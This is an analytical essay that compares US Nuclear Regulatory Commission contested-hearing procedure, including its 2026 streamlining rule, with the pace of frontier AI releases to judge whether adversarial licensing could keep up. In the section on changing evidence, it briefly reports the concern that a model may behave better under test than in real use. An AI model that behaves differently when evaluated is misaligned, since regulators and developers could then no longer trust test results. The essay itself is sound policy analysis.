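# Whether adversarial licensing hearings can keep pace with frontier AI release cycles

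## What a contested licensing hearing is, and what an AI release is

In a contested licensing hearing, someone other than the regulator or the applicant disputes a licence application before a tribunal, which rules on the dispute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has long held such hearings. Individuals, citizens' groups, businesses and governments have taken part in them.

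Frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability, don't go through such a proceeding. The developer tests the model, sometimes with help from government or hired specialists, and then decides whether to release it. Since 2023 legislators, researchers and some company heads have proposed requiring developers to get a licence first, which would mean deciding who may object to one. The usual worry about letting outsiders object is that hearings would take too long. Nuclear hearings have often run for years, while developers release new models every few weeks or months.

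### The nuclear hearing, step by step

The sequence in the NRC's *Contested and Uncontested Hearing Processes for a Combined License (COL) Application* (2020) starts with docketing, when the agency accepts an application for review. Shortly afterwards the NRC publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. Anyone who wants to object then ordinarily has 60 days to file a petition to intervene. (The NRC revised its hearing rules in 2026, mostly to speed them up. The changes apply to proceedings noticed from 3 December 2026.)

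A petitioner has to show standing, which means an interest that the licensing decision could affect. According to the NRC's *Public Involvement in Hearings*, the petition must describe the petitioner's property, financial or other interest and how an order might affect it. Most requests come from people who live or work near the plant, according to the NRC's *The Hearing Process*. Standing is a natural test for a reactor because it has neighbours. A law that applied these hearings to AI models, which have no neighbours, would need a new definition of who counts as affected.

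A petitioner with standing also needs at least one admissible contention, which is a specific and supported objection that the tribunal can decide. Someone who thinks a plant's flood defences are too low, for example, cannot simply say that the plant is dangerous. The petition has to identify the disputed point of law or fact, give the facts or expert opinion behind it and cite the documents. It also has to show a genuine dispute with the applicant on a matter that bears on a finding the NRC must make before it issues the licence. The 2026 revision, described in the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, also requires petitioners to name the legal requirement at stake and say whether the application leaves something out or deals with it badly. The revision did not change the test for standing.

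The applicant and the NRC's own staff have 25 days to answer the petition, and the petitioner has seven days to reply. A licensing board, a panel of legal and technical judges, then usually decides whether to admit the petitioner as an intervenor, a party with the right to dispute the application. The judges are NRC employees but are independent of the staff who review the application. The NRC defended boards as the default tribunal in its proposal for the 2026 revision, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), citing that independence, their expertise and their freedom to work only on adjudications. Either side has a limited right to appeal the admission ruling to the Commission, the up to five members who head the agency. People who do not become parties may make a short statement if the board allows it, but they can take no other part.

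The intervenor, the applicant and the NRC staff must then disclose documents relevant to the admitted contentions within 30 days of the ruling, and update their disclosures monthly. To see the most closely guarded material, which the NRC calls safeguards information, a petitioner must show a need to know and pass a background check. A protective order typically governs how the documents are handled afterwards. An AI hearing would need similar restrictions, since a detailed record of how a model helped with a weapon is hazardous.

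Some contentions end before anyone hears evidence, because the parties settle, the applicant fixes the problem and the board dismisses the contention as moot, or the board rules without a hearing. A petitioner can also file new contentions late by showing good cause, for instance that the applicant has changed the application.

What follows is less like a courtroom drama than the word "adversarial" suggests. In the procedure that applies by default to a combined licence (one that covers both building and operating a reactor), NRC staff describe these steps:

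1. The parties file statements of position and written testimony.
2. They file rebuttals.
3. They send the board questions that they would like it to put to the witnesses.
4. The board holds an oral session and asks the questions itself. A party may cross-examine only if the board finds it necessary for an adequate record.
5. The parties file proposed findings, and the board issues a written decision.

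The losing side can ask the Commission to review the board's decision, and can then appeal the Commission's ruling to a US Court of Appeals. By default the board's decision takes effect immediately, so an appeal does not by itself delay the licence. The delay that matters comes before the decision. Under the older rules, boards generally did not hear evidence until the NRC staff had finished their own review. The 2026 revision has them begin hearing evidence "as soon as practicable".

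### Mandatory hearings and public inquiries

Separately from contested hearings, US nuclear law requires the NRC to hold a mandatory hearing on certain reactor applications, even when nobody objects. Congress added the requirement in 1957, when the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power and legislators thought licensing was too opaque. For decades the mandatory hearing served as a check on the agency staff's work. In its recent form, the commissioners questioned the staff and the applicant, typically in one day, while the public could only watch.

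In June 2026, the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) moved the mandatory hearing to about 30 days after docketing and made it a public meeting near the proposed site. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*, compares the meeting to a town hall, with up to five minutes for each member of the public and no rulings on what they say. The right to request a contested hearing is unchanged.

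The NRC could do this without a change in the statute because the Atomic Energy Act requires a "hearing" but does not define the word. An AI law that required only a hearing on each frontier model might likewise produce a trial-like contest or a public comment session, depending on who ran the agency. If legislators want outsiders to be able to force a ruling, they have to write that into the law.

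In Britain, large and disputed building projects have traditionally gone to a public inquiry. An inspector hears the developer and the objectors in public and writes a report with a recommendation. A minister then decides, and may reject the recommendation. Sir Frank Layfield's inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor took this form, and the energy secretary approved the plant in 1987 after receiving his report. An inquiry can cover more than an NRC hearing (Layfield considered whether the country needed the plant at all), but the person who hears the objectors does not make the binding decision. "Contested hearing" here means the American arrangement, in which the tribunal itself rules.

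### From training run to update

A reactor application covers a specific design and site, which change fairly little during the hearing. A frontier model keeps changing throughout its development and use, so there is no obvious point at which to license it.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divided the process into three stages: assembling the hardware, training, and deployment. The hardware is a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, which the developer may own or rent. In training, the model starts as a structure of random numbers and acquires its abilities by processing enormous amounts of data. What Smith calls deployment is better split up, because a licence could bite at several different points within it:

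- **Internal deployment** is the developer's own use of the model, for example to write code or assist researchers. It can begin before any release, and the public may not know that the model exists.
- **Testing** overlaps with everything else. Evaluators measure what the model can do, and red-teamers try to provoke harmful behaviour. When government or hired specialists do this work and outsiders have no right to take part, it is closed expert review.
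- **Limited release** gives selected customers or testers access.
- **General release** opens the model to everyone, through a website, through an interface that other companies' software can use, or as files to download.
- **Updates** follow. The developer may train the model further, connect it to new tools, or loosen or tighten its safeguards.

"Release" covers both the limited and the general kind, since in each case the model has become available outside the company.

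Once a downloadable model is online, anyone can copy and modify it. Smith gives Meta's Llama series as an example. A regulator who later revoked the licence could stop the developer from distributing more copies but could not recall those already downloaded. Revocation could work for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers. This difference is important for post-deployment review, in which a tribunal hears a challenge after a model is in use and can impose conditions, suspend it or order its withdrawal.

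Smith thought a licence could attach to any of his three stages. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. A simpler scheme would have one licence, granted before development begins, with conditions that apply through to deployment. Or the law could require a licence only for deployment but make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. Smith warned against looking at deployment alone, because a rival state could steal a dangerous model from a badly secured cluster before its developer released it.

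The stage at which a hearing is held also determines what an intervenor could argue about. Before training there is no model to test, so contentions could only address plans, such as the security of the data centre or the tests the developer promises to run. That has some value, but Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, stressed that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so a hearing at this stage is a poor place to settle what a model will be able to do. Between training and release there are test results to dispute, but the developer may already have been using the model internally for some time, and every week of argument costs it money. After release there is evidence from real use, but people are already exposed to whatever harm the hearing was supposed to prevent.

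Nuclear operators who want to change the terms of a licence apply for an amendment, which can bring its own contested hearing. With AI, someone would have to decide which updates are big enough to need a hearing. The tribunal would never finish if it had to hear every update, but requiring no hearings for updates would let a developer license a weak version and then improve it.

### Safety cases, safety frameworks and model families

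Three terms describe what a tribunal might examine in place of a single release.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might claim, for example, that its chatbot gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. It would support the claim with test results and with reasons to think the testers had drawn out the chatbot's full ability. An opponent could raise a contention against any step in that argument.

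A safety framework is a developer's standing set of rules for testing its models and responding to dangerous capabilities. One example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. Such frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. A framework covers many models, while a safety case concerns a particular system in a particular use.

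A model family is a group of models that share a base or design closely enough for one safety argument to cover them. The several sizes of Llama 2, which Meta released together in 2023, are a plausible example, though an intervenor would likely dispute whether one argument covers both the largest and the smallest. Nuclear law has a rough counterpart. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) mentions existing procedures for a proceeding on one reactor design at several sites. Avoiding repeat litigation in this way depends on issue finality, the rule that a question settled in one proceeding cannot be reopened in later ones without special grounds.

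### The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

The idea of licensing frontier models entered American politics in the spring of 2023. In April, Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, told senators that the country needed a licensing regime for advanced models. In May, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above some level of capability and could revoke the licence. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included licensing for advanced models.

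Anderljung and colleagues wrote the fullest early treatment of the idea. They came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and not all of them endorsed every claim in the paper. They defined frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. They conceded that this definition was too imprecise for a regulation, and suggested the amount of computing power used in training as a first proxy. They considered licences for deployment, and potentially for development, as one option alongside a supervisory authority with powers to punish violations. They worried that regulation could stifle innovation, but also that it could move too slowly to keep up with the technology.

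These are historical proposals, written for models that are now long out of date. They also offered little to an intervenor. Anderljung and colleagues wanted external experts to scrutinise models, which would bring in outside knowledge but would not give any outsider the right to a ruling. Smith, writing in January 2024, discussed which department should issue licences and what staff it would need, and thought speed might be the regulator's most important attribute. His scheme includes a regulator and an applicant but no third party.

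### Whether outsiders can contest a model today

None of the current US frontier AI bills identified so far gives outsiders a right to contest a model before its release. Where the bills provide for going to court, only the company or the government may do so. This finding covers only US bills, and other countries' laws may include such a right.

Bills of this kind let a developer ask a judge to review a decision it considers too strict, but they give no equivalent right to a researcher who considers a decision too lenient. General administrative law might let her sue the agency after it has acted, if she could show standing, but the model could already be in use by then.

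## The case that hearings are too slow for frontier AI

A developer would replace a frontier model, probably several times, before a tribunal ruled on it. The number of replacements depends on how long the hearing takes. Nuclear licensing provides a long record for estimating that, though most of the well-known figures cover much more than the hearing.

### How long nuclear hearings took

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has described its past hearings as slow, though in vague terms. According to its press release *NRC Proposes Significantly Restructured Hearing Timeline to Minimize Delays* (2026), past adjudications ran "well past" the 12 to 18 months that the agency now has for most licensing decisions. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reported that the agency also said earlier hearings often took years. Finan's *Advancing Regulatory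 Efficiency* (2025) gives a lower figure: contested hearings sometimes take a year or more to resolve. Finan wrote for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants faster reactor licensing, so she had little reason to understate the delay.

The NRC gave more precise numbers in the cost estimate attached to its proposal for the 2026 revision. Under the older rules, boards took about three and a half months on average to rule on a submitted contention. The evidentiary phase, from written testimony to decision, was supposed to take about nine months but on average took "substantially longer". With the 60 days for filing a petition, a hearing that kept to schedule would take about fourteen and a half months. That excludes any appeal and the wait between the admission ruling and the evidentiary phase while the NRC staff finished their own review.

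A hearing that takes years may delay the application by less than that. An intervenor might file a petition in the first months of an application and get a decision three years later, but the board would spend much of that time waiting for the staff, and the applicant would have had to wait for them anyway. Most of the delay from the hearing itself comes from the evidentiary phase at the end, which takes nine months or more.

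People who complain about slow nuclear licensing often mean the whole licensing time, which is a poor guide to how long hearings take. The combined licence for Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors in Georgia, took about three and a half years, from August 2008 to February 2012. The licence for V.C. Summer 2 and 3 in South Carolina took about four. Finan attributes the delay at both mainly to the AP1000, the reactor design they shared. The NRC had first certified the design in January 2006 after about four years of review, but amendments to meet new rules on aircraft impact kept it under review until December 2011. Vogtle also had to wait for requirements that followed the Fukushima accident. Several other combined licences took six to nine years, largely because the applicants cut their spending when the market worsened. Only four of the eight combined licences that the NRC granted for large reactors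 involved an evidentiary hearing.

The Sizewell B inquiry in Britain is a clearer example of a long hearing, because the hearing itself lasted about 26 months. Layfield took evidence from January 1983 to March 1985, and the minister approved the plant two years later, after Layfield had written his report. But few people would give an AI hearing as broad a remit as Layfield's.

Hearings can be slow even when nobody objects. Finan cites an Idaho National Laboratory analysis that found the NRC's mandatory hearings typically delayed a licence by about six months. The hearing for Hermes 1, a small test reactor, took about four months in 2023. The Hermes 2 hearing still took ten weeks, even though the commissioners worked from written documents.

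A contested hearing under the older rules probably took between a little over one year and several years. Three years is towards the long end, and is a fair figure for a pessimist to use, but it isn't a measured average.

Some of the slowness came from habit more than from law. The NRC admits that it often granted extra time for ordinary reasons, such as a complicated application or a party's commitments in other cases. The law firm Orrick is more critical in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), arguing that many of the problems with contested hearings had little to do with safety or the environment, and that the process stayed formalistic, lengthy and costly despite a major overhaul in 2004. The NRC set out to make hearings faster that year and was trying again 22 years later, so anyone who promises a quick tribunal for AI should explain how it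 would avoid the same problem.

### How often new models arrive

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It released GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in between. The five intervals between these releases span 266 days and average 53 days.

The rest of the industry seems to move at a similar pace. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single capabilities index. It found in 2026 that the lead on this index had changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

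Dividing the length of a hearing by 53 days gives the number of successors that OpenAI would have ready before the ruling, if it kept up its pace:

| Length | What took that long | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | A slow contested hearing | 20 |
| 26 months | Evidence at Sizewell B | 14 |
| 14½ months | The older NRC schedule, with no overruns and no wait for staff | 8 |
| 10 weeks | The uncontested Hermes 2 hearing, on paper | 1 |
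| 60 days | The window for filing an NRC petition | 1 |

The last row is the most damaging. Under the NRC's ordinary timetable, OpenAI would on average have its next model ready before the deadline for objecting to the current one. The board would then wait up to another 32 days for answers and a reply before it had a complete set of papers on whether to admit the petitioner.

The number of hearings would also be a problem. If every release needed a three-year hearing, a developer releasing models at OpenAI's pace would start about seven hearings a year and have about 20 pending at any time. The NRC expects hearing requests in about 15 proceedings a year across the whole US nuclear industry over the next five years, so two such developers would nearly match that number.

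Under the older rules, the same cost estimate says, a proceeding with a hearing request would take about 4,150 hours of NRC staff time, 3,925 hours for the applicant, 1,950 for the petitioner and 4,700 for the judges and their support staff. The NRC had little data for some of these figures, and they average over many cases that never reach an evidentiary hearing. Even so, seven proceedings a year would take roughly 100,000 hours. A frontier developer could easily afford the applicant's share of one proceeding, which is about $1.8 million at the NRC's estimated rate of $459 an hour. Finding enough judges who understand the models would be harder, and the delay would cost the developer far more than the lawyers would.

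### A ruling on an obsolete model

If every release had to wait for its own hearing, the 20 newer models in the table would also be waiting when the ruling on the first model arrived. They would be on the market by then only if the law allowed their release while it held back the first model, which would make no sense.

If there were enough tribunals to hear all the cases at once, a new model would still come out every 53 days, but each would be three years old on release. Customers in September 2026 would have been choosing among models from September 2023, when OpenAI's best was GPT-4. Developers' own staff would have the newest models unless the licence also covered internal deployment. Foreign companies outside the scheme could sell their newest models elsewhere.

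The delay would hurt intervenors as well. An intervenor who spent two thousand hours proving that a model's safeguards were weak might win conditions on a product the developer no longer wanted to sell. The developer could also withdraw the application once a better model was ready, which would end the case without a ruling, and it would have good reason to do so if the intervenor's contention was strong.

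### Evidence that changes during the hearing

A tribunal needs what it is judging to stay unchanged for a while, and even reactor applications don't stay entirely fixed. Late contentions are so common in NRC proceedings that the agency's 2026 proposal set aside time for a second full round of litigation to deal with them. Even a few design changes can add a lot of time, as the history of the AP1000 reactor shows.

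A model on sale changes much more often. Suppose an intervenor argues that users can easily get around a chatbot's refusal to help with biological weapons. In March the developer files test results in reply. In April it retrains the chatbot's refusals, and in May it connects the chatbot to software for planning laboratory work. By June, neither side's tests cover the version customers are using. The retraining may have resolved the intervenor's contention, and the new software may have created a worse problem that nobody has raised in the hearing.

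The tribunal could order the developer to freeze the model until the ruling, though this would also stop the developer from repairing flaws, including the one the intervenor found. It could accept updates and let the parties amend their cases, but then the hearing might never end. Or it could set a cut-off date and rule on the version that existed then. This is probably the most workable choice, but someone would have to decide whether the ruling covers the version now in use, and the parties could dispute that too.

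Test methods also change. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, listed several reasons a test result might mislead. A model may have seen the test questions in its training data, red-teamers tend to look for dangers that people have already imagined, and training may teach a model to behave better under test than in use. The paper also found that developers and researchers had few common standards for evaluating frontier models. Its survey is now two years old, but unreliable tests remain a difficulty for a slow tribunal. If researchers discover halfway through a hearing that a test is unreliable, the intervenor will want to reopen the evidence, and on the merits she should probably be allowed to.

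### What counts as a new model

Carpenter and Ezell studied approval regulation, which they define as a system where a regulator requires a firm to run tests before a later step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Their main example is drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They argue that the FDA can do this job because of several conditions that people tend to take for granted:

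- The regulated unit is clear. It is the molecule, even more than the firm.
- Regulators know which firms develop drugs, and an unapproved drug is hard to sell openly because insurers and doctors would notice.
- Regulators can see that tests are taking place.
- The things that can go wrong are mostly known and measurable. Liver damage, for example, has its own large body of research and statistics.

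Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly, in their view. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a model can pass through several companies, each of which may alter it. One may fine-tune it, or train it further on a narrower set of examples. Another may add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan tasks and use tools. Either change can make the model more dangerous without anyone building a new model in the ordinary sense. Conversely, a developer might train a new model with nearly the same design and data as the last one, and a regulator might reasonably treat the two as one product.

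Regulators need a definition of the product both to decide who must apply and to pool evidence. Reports from thousands of patients are useful because the patients all took the same drug. But if a thousand companies have each modified a model, an incident at one may reveal little about the others. The company that sells the finished product may also be unable to test it properly, because the original developer doesn't share the necessary information.

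A contested hearing would make the definition problem worse. An agency working alone can adopt a rough rule for which updates count as "new" and correct it later. In a hearing, both sides have a lot at stake, so the developer will argue that an update is minor and falls under the existing licence, while the intervenor will argue that it needs a fresh hearing. A tribunal could spend weeks on that dispute before it reached any question about safety.

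Still, Carpenter and Ezell say explicitly that they aren't claiming approval regulation is impossible. They see the definition as a smaller obstacle than the difficulty of enforcing strict test requirements and, perhaps most of all, the lack of established indicators for catastrophic risk. Some features of the industry could help a regulator. Training a frontier model is expensive, which may keep the number of developers small, and it uses so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice a large training run. They also point out that drug approval took most of a century to develop. The US government began in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them from the market, and added the approval requirement decades later.

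### Castro's case against pre-approval

The policy argument about speed resurfaced in the spring of 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order requiring advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release. The White House soon appeared to soften that position. In May, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued against the idea in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He accepted that worries about AI and cybersecurity were legitimate but thought a government veto was the wrong response.

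He argues that timing matters in a competitive global market, and that federal reviews run on slower and less flexible schedules than model development, whose cycles are "often measured in months". He cites the Federal Aviation Administration, which takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. Requiring permission, he says, would bring delay, uncertainty and compliance costs, and companies would experiment less.

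If anything, Castro understates the pace, since OpenAI's releases have come less than two months apart. His aircraft example is weaker, because the five to nine years cover the review of an entire new aircraft and include no hearing for outsiders. Like the AP1000 case, it shows that a federal safety review can be very slow, but not that a review of software has to be.

Castro's other arguments would apply even to a fast review. A government that could hold up a release might use that power to punish a company it disliked. He thinks the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War would have gone very differently if officials could have blocked the company's commercial models. Foreign developers would keep working, and people in the United States could download the models those developers published. He also compares AI models to publishing and speech, for which the United States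 has long rejected prior approval. He would rather give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models in partnership with their developers.

The worry about politics is serious, but it is weaker for a tribunal than for a minister, because independent judges who have to give public reasons would find it harder to block a model as a favour to the White House. But contested hearings would also give a company's rivals and political opponents a new way to slow it down. The point about foreign developers gets stronger with every month of delay, since a two-week wait would hardly change which country's models people use, but a three-year wait certainly could.

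### How far the objection reaches

Hearings would be too slow for frontier AI if every release required one that took years. No plausible improvement in case management would fix this. Even if a regulator copied the older NRC timetable and followed it perfectly, eight successor models would be waiting by the time one model's hearing ended.

But that conclusion depends on choices that a legislature doesn't have to make, including how long the hearing lasts. An AI law could let the tribunal proceed without waiting for the staff's review. The NRC now aims to finish hearings within 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the application. Even six months would be too long for every OpenAI release, since three successors would be ready by then. To finish before the next model arrived, the tribunal would have to get from the first notice to a ruling within about seven weeks. The NRC has never tried to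 run a contested reactor case that fast, but the time between releases doesn't by itself make it impossible.

Another choice is which releases need a hearing. The NRC handles so many amendments to reactor licences that it generally publishes notices of them in monthly batches. Applications to build large reactors nearly always drew a hearing request, but opponents rarely challenge amendments, so the NRC could hold contested hearings while handling a stream of small changes. If an AI developer needed one hearing a year, even a six-month hearing would end well before the next one began.

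AI opponents may not show the same restraint, because an update to a chatbot used by millions of people may attract more public interest than most amendments to a reactor licence. Weak petitions also take time to reject. Boards granted 60 per cent of the hearing requests in contested proceedings over the past 20 years, but they took about three and a half months per ruling. Two models would have been released in the time it took to deny a request.

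The release count may also exaggerate how many separate cases there would be. The six OpenAI models have consecutive version numbers, and one is named as a coding model. Some may share most of their safety argument with the previous model. If so, a ruling on GPT-5.4 could still be useful after GPT-5.5 replaced it. The ratio also holds only if the release schedule stays the same, and the developers choose that schedule.

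The difficulty of defining a model counts against any kind of pre-approval, including closed expert review, so it isn't a special reason to exclude outsiders, though their presence would make the definition more contentious. Frequent releases also give a regulator one advantage. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies behave well in front of the FDA partly because they will soon need its approval for something else. An AI developer that returned every few months would have an even stronger reason to protect its reputation.

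Designing a hearing to handle changing evidence is harder. A short hearing would help because the developer would make fewer updates during it. But an intervenor with only a few weeks would have less time to get access to the model, test it and find an expert willing to testify about the results.

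## The case for deadlines: how US nuclear hearings were shortened in 2026

In 2026 the NRC tried to make contested hearings much shorter without changing what an applicant must prove or who may object. Its final rule, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, appeared in the Federal Register on 3 November. Hearings may have taken years because reactor safety questions need that long to argue, or because the agency's procedures dragged them out. The rule bears on AI because a new AI regulator could avoid procedural delays from the start.

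The NRC evidently thinks procedure accounted for a large part of the hearings' length. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, forecasts that the evidentiary stage will take about 3.5 to 4.5 months, down from nine months or longer. If that forecast is right, either at least half of the old stage was avoidable or the new hearings will be less thorough. Nobody can tell which yet, because no board has held a hearing under the new rule.

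### Where the deadlines came from

Congress set the first deadlines in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which was meant to speed up the building of new reactors. They apply to combined licences for projects that reuse an approved design at an existing reactor site or on similar land next to one. According to the NRC's March 2026 proposal, the agency must finish its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months of docketing an application, finish any hearing within 24 months and decide within 25. A board could still wait for the staff to finish their reviews before hearing evidence, provided it needed no more than six months afterwards.

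Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, was stricter and covered far more applications. It gave the NRC 18 months to reach a final decision on any new reactor, and one year on an application to keep an existing reactor running. Any hearing has to fit within those limits. The order also required the NRC to replace nonbinding milestones with fixed deadlines. The NRC concluded that its existing hearing timetable would exceed the order's limits in most cases "by a significant margin", even if boards stayed on schedule.

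The agency interprets these limits as deadlines for approving applications that its own evaluation finds meet the requirements, not as a duty to approve every application. An AI law with a deadline would need to make this equally clear, or developers would argue that a regulator who missed the deadline had to approve the model.

Under the prevailing view today, the Atomic Energy Act always left room for shorter hearings, because informal hearings satisfy it except for uranium enrichment plants. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, believed the act required formal hearings in every case. Some of the old formality came from that interpretation, which the agency later gave up.

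### What caused the delays, and what the NRC changed

The largest time saving probably comes from letting boards hear evidence before the staff finishes its review. The NRC's announcement, carried in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), describes this as a move from step-by-step proceedings to side-by-side ones. Matt Pociask, the NRC's general counsel, told reporters that a hearing could begin within weeks. He also said, according to The Vanguard USA, that the contested hearing would never be the slowest step because it would end no later than the staff's technical review.

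This remedy would be hard to copy for AI. A reactor applicant already has to wait a year or more for the staff's review, so a hearing that runs alongside it may add no delay. Frontier models don't go through a review that long. If an AI regulator took one month to examine a model, an 11-month hearing starting at the same time would delay the release by another ten months. The hearing could run alongside the developer's own testing, but then the intervenor would be disputing a model that the developer was still changing.

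An early start also means an intervenor has to argue from the application and her own experts' work, because the staff have not yet published their full evaluation. But her evidence can reach the staff while they are still making up their minds. Under the old schedule, it often arrived when they already had a completed review to defend.

Late contentions also caused delays, but banning them would be unfair, since many respond to changes in the application. Instead, the NRC must include a Standard Hearing Completion Date in the hearing notice. According to the National Law Review, certain evidentiary schedules speed up after that date, and a contention that raises a new issue must meet the standards for reopening a closed record. To meet those demanding standards, the party generally has to act promptly, raise a significant safety or environmental issue, and show that the new evidence would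 probably have changed the result.

The NRC proposed setting the cut-off at roughly the time when a board should decide the first round of contentions. It also proposed that a new contention filed late would not count as pending until the board found good cause for its lateness, so an opponent could no longer delay a licence just by filing one.

A cut-off of this sort looks like a sensible way to handle updates to an AI model, because developers retrain models often and most updates wouldn't change the result of a hearing. An exception for serious new issues would still let the intervenor respond if, say, the developer connected the model to laboratory equipment partway through the hearing. But she would have to show that the update probably mattered, and she could hardly do that without testing the new version. The exception would therefore be nearly worthless unless the tribunal also ordered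 the developer to give her access.

The NRC had also let hearings run past its own target dates. In *Model Milestones For NRC Adjudicatory Proceedings*, the NRC (2005) told boards to base each hearing schedule on a standard timetable and then manage the case by that schedule. The timetable wasn't binding, and the agency now admits that hearings sometimes exceeded it substantially. The 2026 rule sets deadlines for boards to rule on hearing requests and contentions, which they can extend only when extraordinary circumstances prevent a timely ruling. It also sets deadlines for the decision that follows the evidence and shortens appeals to the Commission. Legis1 calls the new deadlines enforceable in *Nuclear Regulators Set Faster Deadlines for Licensing Hearings*.

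When a hearing passes its completion date, some schedules get shorter and new issues face a higher bar, but the licence is not automatically granted or refused. The deadline therefore doesn't guarantee a developer a decision by that date. A time-limited challenge for AI would need a rule for what happens if the tribunal runs out of time, because models are released so often that an overrun of a few weeks could matter as much as the ruling.

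PolicyRisk's *Nuke Drama Shortcut* summarizes the March proposal for the opening stage of a hearing. Petitioners would have had 30 days to request a hearing, the other side 10 days to answer, the petitioner seven days to reply, and the board 20 days to rule. That adds up to 67 days, compared with about five and a half months under the older rules, counting the 60-day filing window and the average wait for a ruling. The NRC may have settled on different numbers in the final rule. But 67 days is still longer than the 53-day average between OpenAI's recent releases, so the next model would typically be out before the board had decided whether to grant a hearing. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the NRC also proposed ruling on standing separately from contentions. A board could then turn away a petitioner who lacked standing before anyone had spent time on the substance of her objections.

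The final rule also cuts paperwork. NRC staff no longer have to compile a hearing file for the parties. The other participants have less to disclose, partly because the rule now exempts nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications, which parties commonly left out already. The NRC justified the lighter disclosure by saying that technology had made information more widely available. That reasoning is fair for reactors, since much of an application is in the agency's public online library.

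It would be a poor reason for cutting disclosure in an AI case, because the developer holds the test results, the training records and often the only copy of the model. Its staff's internal messages may be the best evidence that a test was weak or that somebody raised a concern. An AI tribunal would probably have to order more disclosure than the NRC now does, and would have to order it early, which makes the nuclear timetable harder to match.

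The NRC estimated that the proposed changes would together have saved it and hearing participants $51.7 million over five years, or about $690,000 for each of the roughly 15 proceedings a year in which it expects hearing requests. That would be a large saving for a small citizens' group if much of it reached the group, but trivial for a frontier AI developer compared with the cost of holding back a model.

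### Standard, Focused and Expedited hearings

The rule sorts most contested proceedings into three tracks, based on the application's complexity and expected review time. Standard proceedings are for the hardest cases, including most new reactors whose design the NRC hasn't already approved. Focused proceedings cover licence renewals, most amendments and new reactors that use a certified design. Expedited proceedings cover a short list of simple cases, such as small increases in a reactor's permitted power and amendments that follow a template the NRC has already approved. An application can also qualify for the expedited track if it needs no detailed environmental review and relies on an earlier approval with issue finality.

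Reports disagree about how long the three hearing tracks last. The Vanguard USA, citing the American Nuclear Society's news service, gives 18 months for a Standard hearing, 12 for a Focused one and six for an Expedited one. The National Law Review, which cites the rule page by page, describes 18 and 12 months as the usual schedules for reviewing the underlying application. It reports that the NRC expects Standard and Focused hearings themselves to take about 11 to 13.5 months, and Expedited ones less than six.

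The National Law Review's version is very likely right. It fits both the executive order, which gives the agency 18 months for the whole decision on a new reactor, and Pociask's claim that hearings won't outlast the staff's review. Focused hearings presumably fall near the bottom of the 11-to-13.5-month range, since 13.5 months would overrun a 12-month review.

At OpenAI's average of 53 days between releases, the expected hearing lengths work out as follows:

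| Track | Typical application | Expected hearing | Successors ready by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactor with an unapproved design | About 11 to 13.5 months | 6 or 7 |
| Focused | Licence renewal, or new reactor with a certified design | About 11 to 13.5 months | 6 or 7 |
| Expedited | Small increase in permitted power | Under 6 months | Up to 3 |

At 13.5 months, the eighth successor model would be about two weeks from release. Eight would be released during a hearing that followed the older schedule perfectly. So the new timetable isn't much shorter on paper, and most of the improvement would come from boards keeping to it and not waiting for the staff.

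A simple case might end sooner than the table implies. If the 11 to 13.5 months include the second round of litigation that the proposal allowed for late contentions, a hearing without that round could be much shorter. Adding the proposed 67-day opening stage to the 3.5 to 4.5 months now expected for evidence gives six or seven months. This estimate is rough because it mixes proposed and final figures, but it suggests that even a simple case on the main tracks would last through about three releases.

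The idea of separate tracks is more useful to an AI regulator than the lengths of the hearings. A developer's first model with a new dangerous ability could get a long hearing, and a minor update a very short one. The NRC can sort cases this way because it has decades of experience with different kinds of reactor application and can usually tell from the paperwork which kind it has. An AI developer, though, would want to call nearly every new model an update. The regulator would have to choose the track before any outsider had tested the model, and a wrong choice might leave the intervenor only a few weeks to examine a change that needed months.

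The NRC has excluded several kinds of case from the tracks, including enforcement actions and disputes over applications it has denied. It can therefore move quickly on ordinary applications without promising a similar timetable for every dispute about a licence.

### What the NRC dropped, and the argument about fairness

The NRC abandoned two of its proposals after the comment period. Both would have been hard on small intervenors.

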